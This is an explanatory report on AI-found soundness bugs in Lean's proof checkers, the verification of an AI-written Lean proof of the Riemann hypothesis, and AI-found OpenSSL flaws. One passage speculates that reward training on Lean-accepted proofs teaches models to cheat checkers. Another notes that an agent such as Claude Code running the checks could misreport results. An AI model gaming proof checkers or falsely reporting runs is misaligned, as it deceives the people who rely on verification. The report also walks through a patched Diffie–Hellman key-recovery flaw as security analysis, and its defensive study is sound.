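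### Copied flaws and combined flaws

lean4lean, the second checker in the table, is Mario Carneiro's project to write a Lean kernel in Lean and prove that it follows Lean's theory. It had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for these types came from there. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* calls it "not really an independent implementation". Running it next to the official kernel gave no protection against this flaw, and neither would ten more ports.

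Carneiro's proof doesn't yet cover the types involved. De Moura expects that finishing it would have exposed the bug. This is plausible because a missing check should leave a step that nobody can prove.

nanoda's failure was a different matter. Its bug had nothing to do with the official kernel's, and it was in an unrelated part of a program by another author in another language. One checker had a place it did not inspect, and the other had a kind of expression it wrongly accepted. Kumar's proof put that kind of expression in that place. Knight and Leveson had also found that unrelated faults could make two programs fail on the same input, but they tested random inputs, whereas this input was built to trigger both faults.

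Writing a checker without borrowing code prevents copied flaws, but combined flaws need a different remedy, because one proof can exploit flaws that are completely unrelated.

### Why the failure rates do not multiply

If two checkers fail independently, the chance that both accept an honest mistake is the product of their failure rates, because an honest author doesn't know where the checkers' flaws are and hits one only by accident.

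An author who searches for flaws doesn't depend on accidents. Let *F*_A be the set of false proofs that checker A accepts, and *F*_B the set that checker B accepts. The search succeeds if it finds a single member of

*F*_A ∩ *F*_B.

The false proofs that both checkers accept may be an extremely small share of all false proofs. That would make finding one by accident unlikely, but it wouldn't protect against a search guided by how the checkers work.

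The search is also easier than the tiny joint probability suggests, because the searcher can attack the checkers separately. Two four-digit combination locks are a useful comparison. A thief who learns only whether both locks are open has up to 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million combinations to try. A thief who can test each lock separately has at most 10,000 + 10,000 = 20,000. Lean's checkers are public programs, so anyone can study and test one without involving the other. The total effort is roughly

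*c*_A + *c*_B + *c*_join,

where the first two terms are the effort of finding a flaw in each checker and the last is the effort of fitting both flaws into one proof. A third checker adds to the effort instead of multiplying it.

Some flaws can't be combined, and then no amount of effort is enough. Every checker must also have a flaw at the time. If *q* is the chance that a given version of a checker contains a flaw the searcher can find, and these chances are independent, then *k* checkers are all vulnerable with probability *q*ᵏ. With *q* at one half, that is 1 in 4 for two checkers and 1 in 32 for five. So more checkers help, but the failure rate on random proofs is almost no use for estimating *q*, because a checker could handle every proof written in good faith correctly for a decade and still have one flaw that an attacker can use every time.

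### Was the timing a coincidence?

Jeremy Chen reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed, only a week before Gopinathan reported the kernel bug. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but de Moura says Kumar can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggested that the reports came so close together because models strong enough to find this kind of bug had recently become available.

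Some evidence fits Breitner's hypothesis. Patrick Hulin had used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a different kernel bug, and Lean released a fix for it on July 22, three days before Kumar published his proof, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026). This doesn't settle the matter, because Kumar's model could have been strong and also have read the report.

Unless this was a coincidence, using several checkers offers less protection. If the model had read the report, a public notice about one checker supplied half of what was needed to attack anyone who hadn't updated. If stronger models were the cause, a new model may make it possible to find flaws in several checkers at about the same time. The values of *q* would then rise together, and multiplying them would understate the risk.

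### The bugs that AI found that summer

Lean recommends the comparator tool for checking proofs that may have been written to deceive. It exports the finished proof, compares it with a trusted statement of the theorem, and keeps the code that produced the proof from interfering. Hulin's bug couldn't get past comparator, because the attacker's code had to run in the same process as the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) acknowledges that the Collatz bug could get past it.

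The next release contained twelve changes to the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) classifies five of them as fixes for definite soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the Collatz bug. Two of these five bugs affected users of comparator. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove False, which he had found with the company's internal models.

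| Flaw | Found by | What would have caught a false proof |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared variable inside a definition | Hulin with GPT-5.6 Sol | comparator |
| Uninspected argument (Collatz) | Kumar with AI assistance | A current version of nanoda |
| Equality test that depended on earlier questions | Selsam with OpenAI's models | nanoda |
| Data taken out of a proof | Selsam with OpenAI's models | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
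| Overflow in a memory counter | Selsam with OpenAI's models | Any kernel that does not use Lean's runtime |

The equality bug came from a shortcut in which the kernel remembered which expressions it had already found equal. If it had found *a* equal to *b* and *b* equal to *c*, it could treat *a* and *c* as equal, even where a direct comparison would have failed. A carefully built definition made the kernel give different answers at two stages of the same check. Most separately written checkers reject this definition, but Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* shows that two, rpylean and nyaya, accepted it, as did the older official kernels.

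The fourth bug in the table raises the most doubt about the case for separate checkers. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it must stop people from taking data out of a proof. Otherwise somebody could store "true" in one proof and "false" in another, take both out, and conclude that true equals false. The kernel therefore checks whether a value is a proof of a proposition before taking a field out of it. When the kernel couldn't determine this, it treated the value as if it were not a proof instead of rejecting the expression.

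nanoda accepted the same bogus proof, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026), while lean4lean is believed not to have the bug. So the separately written checker shared this flaw and the ported one apparently did not. Bailey may have followed the official kernel's approach here, or made the same mistake himself. Either way, a user with the latest versions of both the kernel and nanoda would have had no protection until somebody reported the bug.

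Lean Kernel Arena also has two variations on this attack. In *Test "proj-of-subst-prop"*, the proof extracts the data with a projection, and both an old official kernel and a checker called still-nanoda accept it. In *Test "rec-of-subst-prop"*, the proof extracts the data without a projection, and the old kernel accepts it but still-nanoda rejects it. Whether a second checker helps can therefore depend on which exploit an attacker chooses.

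The memory bug resembles the overflow in the lean-zip case. Lean's runtime counts a program's references to each object, and an attacker with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory could make the counter start again from zero. The runtime would then release memory that the kernel was still using. nanoda runs without Lean's runtime, so this flaw couldn't affect it.

AI models also found seven bugs in the proof assistant Rocq during 2026, and Breitner describes a short spike of discoveries across several systems.

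### A flaw outside the kernel

The security company Trail of Bits found a related problem while testing GPT-5.6 on code review. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw in the function that extracts part of a string. When asked for one byte at an extremely large position, the function should return an empty string according to its Lean definition, but the compiled version returned the whole original string. The company derived a contradiction from this mismatch, and used it to write a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem.

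The false proof passed because it asked Lean to trust the result of compiled code, not because of a kernel bug. Lean records that request as an extra axiom, or assumption, which anyone can see by printing the theorem's list of axioms. This check is simple, follows fixed rules, and works whoever wrote the proof, but only if the user runs it and knows which axioms to expect.

### How fast the fixes came, and how much that helps

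Lean's developers released a patch for the Collatz bug on the day of Gopinathan's report. A developer proposed a fix for the memory-safety part of the string function problem about 90 minutes after Trail of Bits reported it, and the fix was merged in about three hours. The remaining mismatch took five days to fix. The September 14 release included fixes for Selsam's three bugs.

These times are counted from the report, but the bugs were older. Lean 4.28.0, for instance, accepts the Arena's tests for the Collatz bug and for several of the August exploits. Anyone who found one of these bugs and kept quiet could have used it until someone else noticed. Fast fixes shorten the period in which a known bug is dangerous, but the only remedy for unknown bugs is to look for them before an attacker does, and AI helps with that too. Every AI-found bug in the table reached Lean's developers, so that summer's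 searches probably left the kernel safer than it had been in the spring.

### Whether more checkers are the answer

De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof passed only by exploiting different bugs in two programs, but that users need current versions of both. The Collatz case supports the second point, since a version of nanoda only a week newer would have rejected the proof. Selsam's fourth-row bug shows that two current checkers aren't always enough. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one command now rechecks a proof with the official kernel and four others, including con-leche, a verified checker written in response to these bugs.

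The Arena's results give some idea of how much the extra checkers help. In late November, Lean Kernel Arena listed 36 checkers, and nine of them accepted at least one of the 97 invalid proofs, for a total of 29 errors. But six of the nine accepted the same proof, which involves a nested type. Those six are written in five languages, and one of them, described in Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*, was written by AI agents using Claude Code. Some of the others are probably related, judging by their names, but the six appear to come from at least four projects. Eckhardt and Lee predicted this pattern, in which separately written programs fail on the same hard input.

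The other 27 checkers accepted no invalid proof, although some skipped a few. That is a good result, but the Arena's tests are public and many come from known bugs, so developers can correct their checkers against them. The result is weaker evidence about flaws nobody has found yet.

In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who co-created the proof assistant Isabelle, objects to how much Lean's kernel has to do, because that leaves more to get wrong. He acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. The kernel of HOL Light, an older proof assistant, is about 500 lines long and implements only a few basic rules. Ordinary library code builds complicated types and recursive functions from those rules, so a mistake in that code usually makes a proof fail instead of making a false one succeed. Lean's kernel handles nested types itself, and the Collatz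 bug was in that code.

Paulson observes that the systems that seem to need everything in the kernel are those that store complete proofs. His argument is strong on this point, but storing proofs also lets nanoda, or any other program, recheck them later. A system that keeps only the finished theorem has to record the proof steps in some other way before a second checker can examine them. Breitner's tool lean-inductive-models takes a middle course by translating Lean's complicated types into simpler ones. It caught both exploits that an OpenAI agent built from the equality bug.

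In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), Thomas Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing, takes some reassurance about Lean's theory from a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner. Werner showed that standard set theory can be translated into a type theory like Lean's, and that a version of that type theory can be translated back into set theory with some additional axioms. This suggests that Lean's logic is about as trustworthy as the mathematics most people already accept. The Collatz case doesn't change that conclusion because, as de Moura stresses, the bug was in the kernel's code and not in the theory.

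Hales's figures also show why the code matters more than it used to. The Kepler proof took people about 20 work-years and came to roughly 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 11 days. Nobody can read a proof of that length closely, so readers have to rely on the checkers to catch problems they might have noticed in a short proof.

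### A bet on the next false proof

Breitner says he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless somebody explicitly told it to, only publicity stunts made to look as if one had. Max and Thomas, who wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, are less sure this will last, because companies train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, and such training often teaches models to cheat. Max adds that it is unclear whether OpenAI's researchers found all of their bugs deliberately or whether some came up when a model cheated in training.

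Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether, within a year, an AI-generated false proof will pass comparator and then survive at least 48 hours of discussion by experienced Lean programmers. Max, who has a background in security and formal methods, is betting that one will. Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms, is betting against it, although he expects more soundness bugs and more cheating.

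Thomas's argument relies on checks that work differently from a kernel. If someone writes the faulty Collatz definition as ordinary source code, for example, Lean's front end rejects it. A program could run that test on every definition in a proof, and an exploit built to fool kernels would have to pass this test and many others. This extends Littlewood and Miller's argument for using different methods to someone who is looking for gaps. Thomas worries most about large proofs. He thinks reviewers can find a small exploit in a small proof, but a small exploit somewhere in 100 million lines is "a completely different story".

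## The Riemann proof and the checker that Claude wrote

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers can differ from its expected value. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, declared "full confidence" in the proof.

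Claude also took part in the checking. It had written con-leche, one of the programs that accepted the proof, as well as a proof that con-leche cannot accept a false theorem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to run the checks he published in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo also used Claude Code for the checks he reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

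The proof is correct. The relevant questions are which checks justified people's confidence in it and whether those checks would have stopped a false proof from the same author.

### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading figure in formalized mathematics, set out four questions to ask about an AI-written Lean proof in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists them, and the Lean and Mathlib communities answered each one:

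1. Does the formal statement match the informal one? The statement was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people had compiled it, and they all obtained the same exported proof.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Two tools had compared the theorem Alpöge proved with Mathlib's statement and found them identical.
4. Does the proof rely on a bug in Lean's kernel? The official kernel, con-leche, a Rust version of con-leche called con-ron, and several other checkers had accepted the proof.

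AI-written proofs don't always pass the first test. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. In his Xena post, Buzzard counts about 290 theorems with such code, and for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked Lean code could easily assume so.

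A statement can also look right but be false. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample. This mistake does less harm than a vacuous statement, because nobody can prove a false statement.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as proofs written to deceive, so its advice to use comparator applies to both.

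### The chain from statement to verdict

| Link | Who wrote it or ran it | A flaw that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Contributors to Mathlib | A definition that differs from what mathematicians mean |
| Proof, 17 million lines | Claude, with Alpöge | An exploit aimed at the checkers |
| Export | Lean's export tool, run by many people | A definition that the tool changes |
| Statement comparison | Lean's developers (comparator) and probably Claude (con-leche's version) | A redefined term that the tool overlooks |
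| con-leche | Claude, supervised by Breitner | An error that the compiler or runtime introduces |
| con-leche's own proof | Claude, supervised by Breitner | A theorem that is too weak, or a false one that exploits a kernel bug |
| Official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean | People | Soundness bugs that one proof can exploit together |
| Repeated builds and checks | Sutherland and Rubinstein with Claude Code, and dozens of others | A wrong report, or a flaw in a tool that everyone used |

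The statement is the strongest link in this chain. In Mathlib, the Riemann hypothesis is that for every complex number *s*,

ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* ≠ 1 and *s* ∉ {−2, −4, −6, …} ⇒ Re(*s*) = ½.

Mathematicians already know about the zeros at the negative even numbers. The zeta function has no finite value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added this theory, including the statement, to Mathlib. As part of that work, Loeffler and Stoll also proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. This is some evidence that the definitions are right, since a wrong definition would probably have made it harder to prove known results. People had therefore settled the specification well before anyone had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

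This is less true of the other four theorems in Alpöge's release. They extend the hypothesis to Dirichlet *L*-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, the four theorems are stated in a short file in the release itself, which Alpöge wrote with Claude. Claude therefore helped write both their specification and their proofs, so someone else had to read the statements. Rubinstein's verification page prints all five statements and explains why they mean what they should. The communities' certificate covers only the Riemann hypothesis.

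If people have to trust its author, the proof itself is the weakest part, because nobody has read it. It fills 175,187 files and has no comments. Sutherland confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out an extra assumption of the kind Trail of Bits used for its "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that a text search also found no placeholders for missing steps. But Maier adds that some of the code skips Lean's usual front-end checks, which leaves the kernel as the only safeguard there. The front end would have stopped July's false Collatz proof, so skipping it makes a second and third kernel more valuable.

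### What the export and the rebuilds add

The separate checkers read an exported proof of 61.6 gigabytes. Most mistakes by the export tool would do no harm. If the tool garbled a step, the checkers would probably reject that step, and if the tool produced a different valid argument, the theorem would still be true.

A mistake in a definition could matter more. If the tool always changed Mathlib's definition of the zeta function in the same way, the comparison would find no difference, because the trusted statement goes through the same tool and both files would contain the same wrong definition. This failure is unlikely, since such a change would probably break the proofs that use the definition. The official kernel and lean4lean also checked Lean's compiled files without the export.

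The people who rebuilt the proof guarded against tampering on any one machine. Maier reports that a sandboxed build with no network access produced an export identical to the original build's. Sutherland found that all 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte. However, everyone who rebuilt the proof used Lean's own compiler and export tool, so a flaw in either could affect all their results.

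### What con-leche's proof establishes

After the soundness bugs of that summer, Joachim Breitner wanted a checker whose acceptance would guarantee that a proof was good. On July 30, he began his first attempt with Claude, a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simpler system based on set theory. Let [*e*] be the set that represents a Lean expression *e*. Whenever the checker replaced *e* with *e*′, it would prove that [*e*] = [*e*′], and whenever it determined that *e* had type *t*, it would prove that [*e*] ∈ [*t*].

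This kind of checker needs no general proof of correctness, because it produces a new justification for every theorem it accepts. Within a few weeks, Breitner got one to handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but producing the justifications made it too slow for practical use, and he abandoned it.

With con-leche, the justification happens only once. de Moura describes the result: Claude's Fable and Opus models wrote the checker in Lean, under Breitner's close supervision, and proved that for any environment *E*, meaning a full collection of definitions and theorems,

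con-leche accepts *E* ⇒ *E* has a model in set theory.

A model represents every type as a set and every expression of that type as a member of the set. Lean treats a proposition as a type and its proofs as members of that type. The proposition False has no proofs, so the model represents it as the empty set. A proof of False would have to be a member of the empty set, so an environment that contains such a proof has no model, and con-leche cannot accept that environment.

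This theorem rules out programming mistakes of the kind behind the Collatz bug, as long as the computer runs con-leche as written. It also addresses the worry that Lean's logic is inconsistent. It does not guarantee that con-leche accepts every good proof. On November 20, the versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean declined the Riemann proof because they didn't support one of its types. A newer version of con-leche accepted it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. By November 22, con-ron had accepted it too, according to Maier.

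The theorem assumes only that the set theory used for the model is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system as strong as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency. If con-leche accepted everything Lean's rules allow, and Claude had proved, with no assumptions, that everything con-leche accepts is consistent, the result would have contradicted Gödel's theorem.

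Mathematicians know fairly precisely how strong the assumption has to be. Lean's logic is consistent exactly if standard set theory remains consistent after adding the axiom that infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals" exist. These are infinite sizes so large that the standard axioms cannot prove they exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) sharpened this result by showing that Lean's logic and the extended set theory prove the same statements in the language of second-order arithmetic, which covers whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

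The Riemann hypothesis has an equivalent form in this language, Robin's inequality:

σ(*n*) < *e*^γ · *n* · ln ln *n* for every whole number *n* > 5040.

Here σ(*n*) is the sum of the divisors of *n*, and γ is a constant of about 0.577. If the hypothesis were false, some number *n* would break the inequality, and a finite calculation would prove that it does. The extended set theory could carry out that calculation. By Bresolin and Mamino's theorem, it could also prove the inequality, because Lean can, so it would be inconsistent. The valid Lean proof therefore implies that the Riemann hypothesis is true if the extended set theory is consistent, without assuming that inaccessible cardinals exist. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with existing Lean work to derive Robin's inequality, and that the result passed a full run of comparator.

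### Flaws that appear in no source code

con-leche's consistency proof is about its source code, but a computer runs the machine code that a compiler makes from it. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described how a compiler can add a flaw that nobody will find in any source code. The attack works on a compiler that compiles itself:

1. The attacker changes the compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program.
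2. Anyone who reads the compiler's source could see this change. The attacker therefore makes another one, so that whenever the compiler compiles a new version of itself, it adds both changes.
3. The attacker compiles the altered compiler, installs it, and deletes both changes from the source.

The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean, so reading or verifying it won't reveal either change. Anyone who rebuilds the compiler has to use the altered one, which puts both changes back.

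Lean's compiler is largely written in Lean, so the attack is possible in principle. An altered compiler could recognize con-leche and make the compiled version accept one false theorem. The consistency proof would still be true of the source code, but everyone who built con-leche with that compiler would get the same bad program. An accidental bug is much more likely than such an attack, and Lean's runtime had already contained two overflows, the one that the lean-zip test exposed and the one in its memory counter.

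David Wheeler, a computer scientist, developed a test for Thompson's attack that uses a second compiler. Write *c*(*s*) for the program that compiler *c* makes from source *s*. Let *A* be the compiler under suspicion, *s* its source code, and *T* another compiler for the same language. The tester compiles *s* twice:

*X*₁ = *T*(*s*), then *X*₂ = *X*₁(*s*).

Different compilers produced *X*₁ and *A*, so their machine code differs. But if both are faithful versions of *s*, they behave the same way and produce identical output when they compile *s*. If *A* came from compiling its own source, *X*₂ should therefore match *A* byte for byte. If *A* contains Thompson's flaw and *T* does not, *X*₂ will lack the flaw and differ from *A*. In his 2009 dissertation, Wheeler found a match when he tested the widely used GCC compiler and a mismatch when he tested a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

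The second compiler can have other flaws, as long as it has no hidden code that would reproduce the same flaw in *A*. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so the test misses ordinary bugs in *s*. It also misses a hidden flaw that both compilers share. A mismatch doesn't show which compiler caused it, and the cause may be harmless if a compiler's output varies from run to run.

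### How con-ron uses a second compiler

Wheeler's test needs a second compiler for the same language, which is hard to find for a language like Lean that has one main implementation. Breitner got around this by using AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has its own compiler and runtime. To make sure the translation, con-ron, followed the original, he used Aeneas, the tool that Microsoft's engineers use for SymCrypt, to prove in Lean that the Rust program refines con-leche's algorithm. This means con-ron returns a verdict only where the algorithm allows it. If the AI had made a translation mistake that broke this property, the proof should have failed.

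De Moura argues for running both because any remaining soundness bug in con-leche is most likely in Lean's compiler or runtime, and Rust's compiler and runtime are very unlikely to have the same bug. This is convincing for accidental bugs such as the memory-counter overflow, which could not affect con-ron.

Comparing the verdicts of con-leche and con-ron is a narrower test than Wheeler's. He compares whole programs, so a match covers every input they might receive. When con-leche and con-ron both accept a proof, their agreement covers only that proof, so users have to run both programs again for each new one. A compiler flaw that affects only other proofs would go unnoticed. The comparison is still enough for someone who just wants to know whether the Riemann proof is valid.

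Using two compilers also can't reveal a mistake that both programs contain. con-ron deliberately follows con-leche's algorithm, so if the consistency theorem is weaker than people think, con-ron has the same weakness. con-ron's trusted base includes Aeneas, as SymCrypt's does. Lean's standard distribution and the Rust compiler both use LLVM, a set of tools for producing machine code, so the two programs' compilers are not completely separate.

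### Whether the checking is circular

The checking isn't circular, because there are reasons to trust the Riemann proof besides con-leche, and reasons to trust con-leche besides Claude's word.

People wrote the official kernel, and it checked con-leche's proof. If Claude had misunderstood Lean's logic and built that misunderstanding into con-leche, the proof should have failed at the step that depended on it. If only con-leche had checked the proof, a fault in con-leche might have led it to accept a faulty argument for its own correctness.

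Bugs in the official kernel prompted Breitner to build con-leche, so the guarantee depends partly on the program that con-leche was meant to replace. To exploit this, a dishonest author would have to leave a hole in con-leche, use a kernel bug to get con-leche's own proof accepted despite the hole, and then use the hole in the Riemann proof. Lean began shipping con-leche in October, but the version that accepted the Riemann proof was newer, so the dates don't rule this out. Lean's recheck command makes it easy to guard against this by checking con-leche's own proof with nanoda and lean4lean.

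A kernel can't detect that a consistency theorem is true but too weak. If the definition of "has a model" were so loose that every environment had one, the theorem would be a vacuous specification, so someone has to read the definition. Breitner supervised the work closely, and readers can compare the definition with a human-written standard, because it follows a model of Lean's logic that Mario Carneiro had already worked out.

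The best answer to the charge of circularity is that the other checks don't depend on con-leche or con-ron. People wrote the statement, comparator, the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean. Claude wrote only the proof, which nobody has to trust because those programs check it. According to Sutherland, by the evening of November 20 the official kernel and lean4lean had accepted all 175,187 compiled files, nanoda had accepted the full export, and the statement comparison in comparator had passed.

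con-leche and con-ron still added something. One of the bugs that Daniel Selsam found had fooled both the official kernel and nanoda, and lean4lean takes some of its code from the official kernel. If those three still shared an undiscovered flaw, their agreement would mean little. con-leche's consistency proof gives a reason to expect it to hold in that situation.

Another result from the same autumn comes closer to being circular. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list. He considers the existence of a proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is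 right.

That evidence counts against only one kind of wrong definition. If a definition had wrongly left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and no valid proof could exist. But if a definition were too broad and let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would be weaker than the intended one and still provable. Alpöge avoided this problem for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib already had the statement he needed.

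### Checks run by Claude Code

Sutherland and Rubinstein relied on Claude Code to start the programs, monitor them and collect the results. An agent doing this could use the wrong settings, misread a log or report a success that never happened. A proof checker does not protect against false reports about what it did.

The protection comes from other people being able to repeat the work. Sutherland published the exported proof, its digital fingerprint, the logs and the commands. Anyone with a suitable machine can download the file, confirm the fingerprint and run con-leche in under four minutes on 64 processor threads. Rubinstein published his scripts and a dated log of problems. He also links to a separate rebuild by Elliot Arledge, who ran nanoda again. Rubinstein's and Sutherland's reports agree, but they are weaker evidence than two reports made with different tools, because the same tendency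 in Claude Code could affect both. Typing the commands by hand removes this dependence on Claude Code.

The published accounts differ on whether the official kernel had accepted the exported proof by November 21. The communities' statement that day listed the kernel among the checkers that had accepted it, but Maier wrote that the kernel's run on the full export was still going the next morning. The discrepancy mattered little because the kernel had already accepted every compiled file, though Buzzard had said he was waiting for the comparator run, which includes the kernel's check of the export.

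### A shorter proof and a readable one

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a new version of the proof, also written with Claude. It proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein ran comparator on it with six kernels: the official one, a variant that stops if its memory becomes corrupted, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. All six accepted it after five hours. Rubinstein ran comparator without its usual sandbox, which his computers didn't allow, but Sutherland's runs with the sandbox gave the same verdict.

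The shorter proof is a rewrite of the first, and Claude worked on both, so it is not independent evidence in the way a new argument by different authors would be. But it eases Thomas's worry about exploits hidden in very large proofs, because a small team can search its 76,000 lines.

People also want to understand the argument, but nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain all of it. A prose version that he drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he decided not to publish it. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with help from Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but does not yet prove any of them outright.

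A complete written proof that mathematicians could follow would test Alpöge's argument without relying on Lean's logic, its compiler or any of its kernels. Prose can also fail as a check. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it, according to Torres.

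## OpenSSL: AI finds the flaws and writes some of the fixes

OpenSSL is the best-known example of encryption code without a machine-checked proof. Web servers, mail servers and apps use this open-source library to encrypt connections and check who is at the other end. Its safety depends on careful maintainers, tests, and outsiders who search the code for flaws. In 2026, AI systems did much of that searching and wrote some of the fixes.

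### Sound mathematics, faulty code

OpenSSL can fail even if nobody breaks a cipher. Much of its code reads certificates, files and network messages from untrusted sources. Only one of the twelve flaws OpenSSL fixed in January 2026 was in the code of a cipher.

Code that carries out the mathematics can also be wrong. In June OpenSSL fixed a flaw in one form of Diffie–Hellman, a method by which two computers agree on a secret key. One computer holds a secret number *x*, receives a number *Y* from the other, and calculates *Y*ˣ mod *p*, where *p* is a large public prime. This is safe only if *Y* belongs to a certain group with *q* members, where *q* is also a very large prime. The computer therefore checks first that

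*Y*^*q* ≡ 1 (mod *p*).

As OpenSSL (2026) explained in its June advisory, the library took *q* from the other computer's message instead of from its own key. An attacker could use this in four steps:

1. Choose a small prime *r* that divides (*p* − 1)/*q*, and send *r* in place of *q*, along with a *Y* for which *Y*^*r* ≡ 1.
2. Pass the check, because the library now runs it with *r*.
3. Work out which of only *r* possible values *Y*ˣ has, which gives the remainder of *x* after division by *r*.
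4. Repeat with other small primes and combine the remainders.

For example, if dividing a secret below 105 by 3, 5 and 7 leaves remainders of 2, 3 and 2, the secret must be 23. Real secrets are vastly larger, but the same method recovers them after a small number of exchanges.

The code applied a correct mathematical test to the wrong number. OpenSSL rated the flaw Low because few programs use this kind of exchange with long-lived keys. But it was the only one of June's 18 flaws to affect OpenSSL's FIPS module, the part of the library that laboratories test for US government use.

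The most serious flaw of September was simpler. It could make OpenSSL send pieces of a computer's memory without encrypting them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenSSL Fixes High-Severity DTLS Flaw That Can Leak Heap Memory Unencrypted* (2026). The OpenSSL flaws described here are all mistakes in code, but the mathematics can fail too, as OpenAI and Anthropic reported in December of some cryptography now in use online.

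### What OpenSSL's advisories confirm

AISLE, a security company, sells a system that uses several AI models to find flaws and propose fixes. AISLE reports that the system found all twelve of January's flaws and that OpenSSL adopted its fixes for five of them. *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, by AISLE co-founder Fort, reports that it also found five of the seven flaws fixed in April, and puts the total since September 2025 at 20 flaws and 10 fixes.

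Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory [27th January 2026]*, credits AISLE's researchers with reporting all twelve flaws and writing five of the fixes, one of them with an OpenSSL developer. Someone from another company also reported one of the twelve, a month after AISLE did. OpenSSL names who reported and fixed each flaw, so anyone can check these counts.

The April count is accurate but makes AISLE's contribution look larger than it was. OpenSSL (2026) credits AISLE on five flaws, but other people had already reported two of them. For one of those two, AISLE's report was the sixth in under seven weeks. AISLE wrote two of April's fixes, so Fort's total of ten requires three more from September 2025, one for each flaw that AISLE reported then. OpenSSL (2025) credits Fort with at least one of those three.

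In June, OpenSSL gave most of the credit to Anthropic. It credited Alex Gaynor of Anthropic with finding seven flaws, including the one in Diffie–Hellman, and with writing two fixes. It credited the only High-severity flaw to Thai Duong of the security company Calif "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research". Gaynor's credits don't mention a model, but SecurityWeek's *OpenSSL Patches High-Severity Vulnerability Found With AI* suggests that Anthropic's Mythos may have helped him. In August, Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory [25th August 2026]*, credited two flaws and one fix to Trail of Bits working with OpenAI.

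| Advisory | Flaws | Reported by AISLE, Anthropic or people working with an AI company | Fixes they wrote or co-wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 27 | 12 | 12 | 5 |
| April 7 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| June 9 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| August 25 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 46 | 29 | 11 |

Someone else had reported five of the 29 first. The table is only a rough measure of what AI found, because other reporters may have used AI without saying so and Gaynor may have found some flaws without it.

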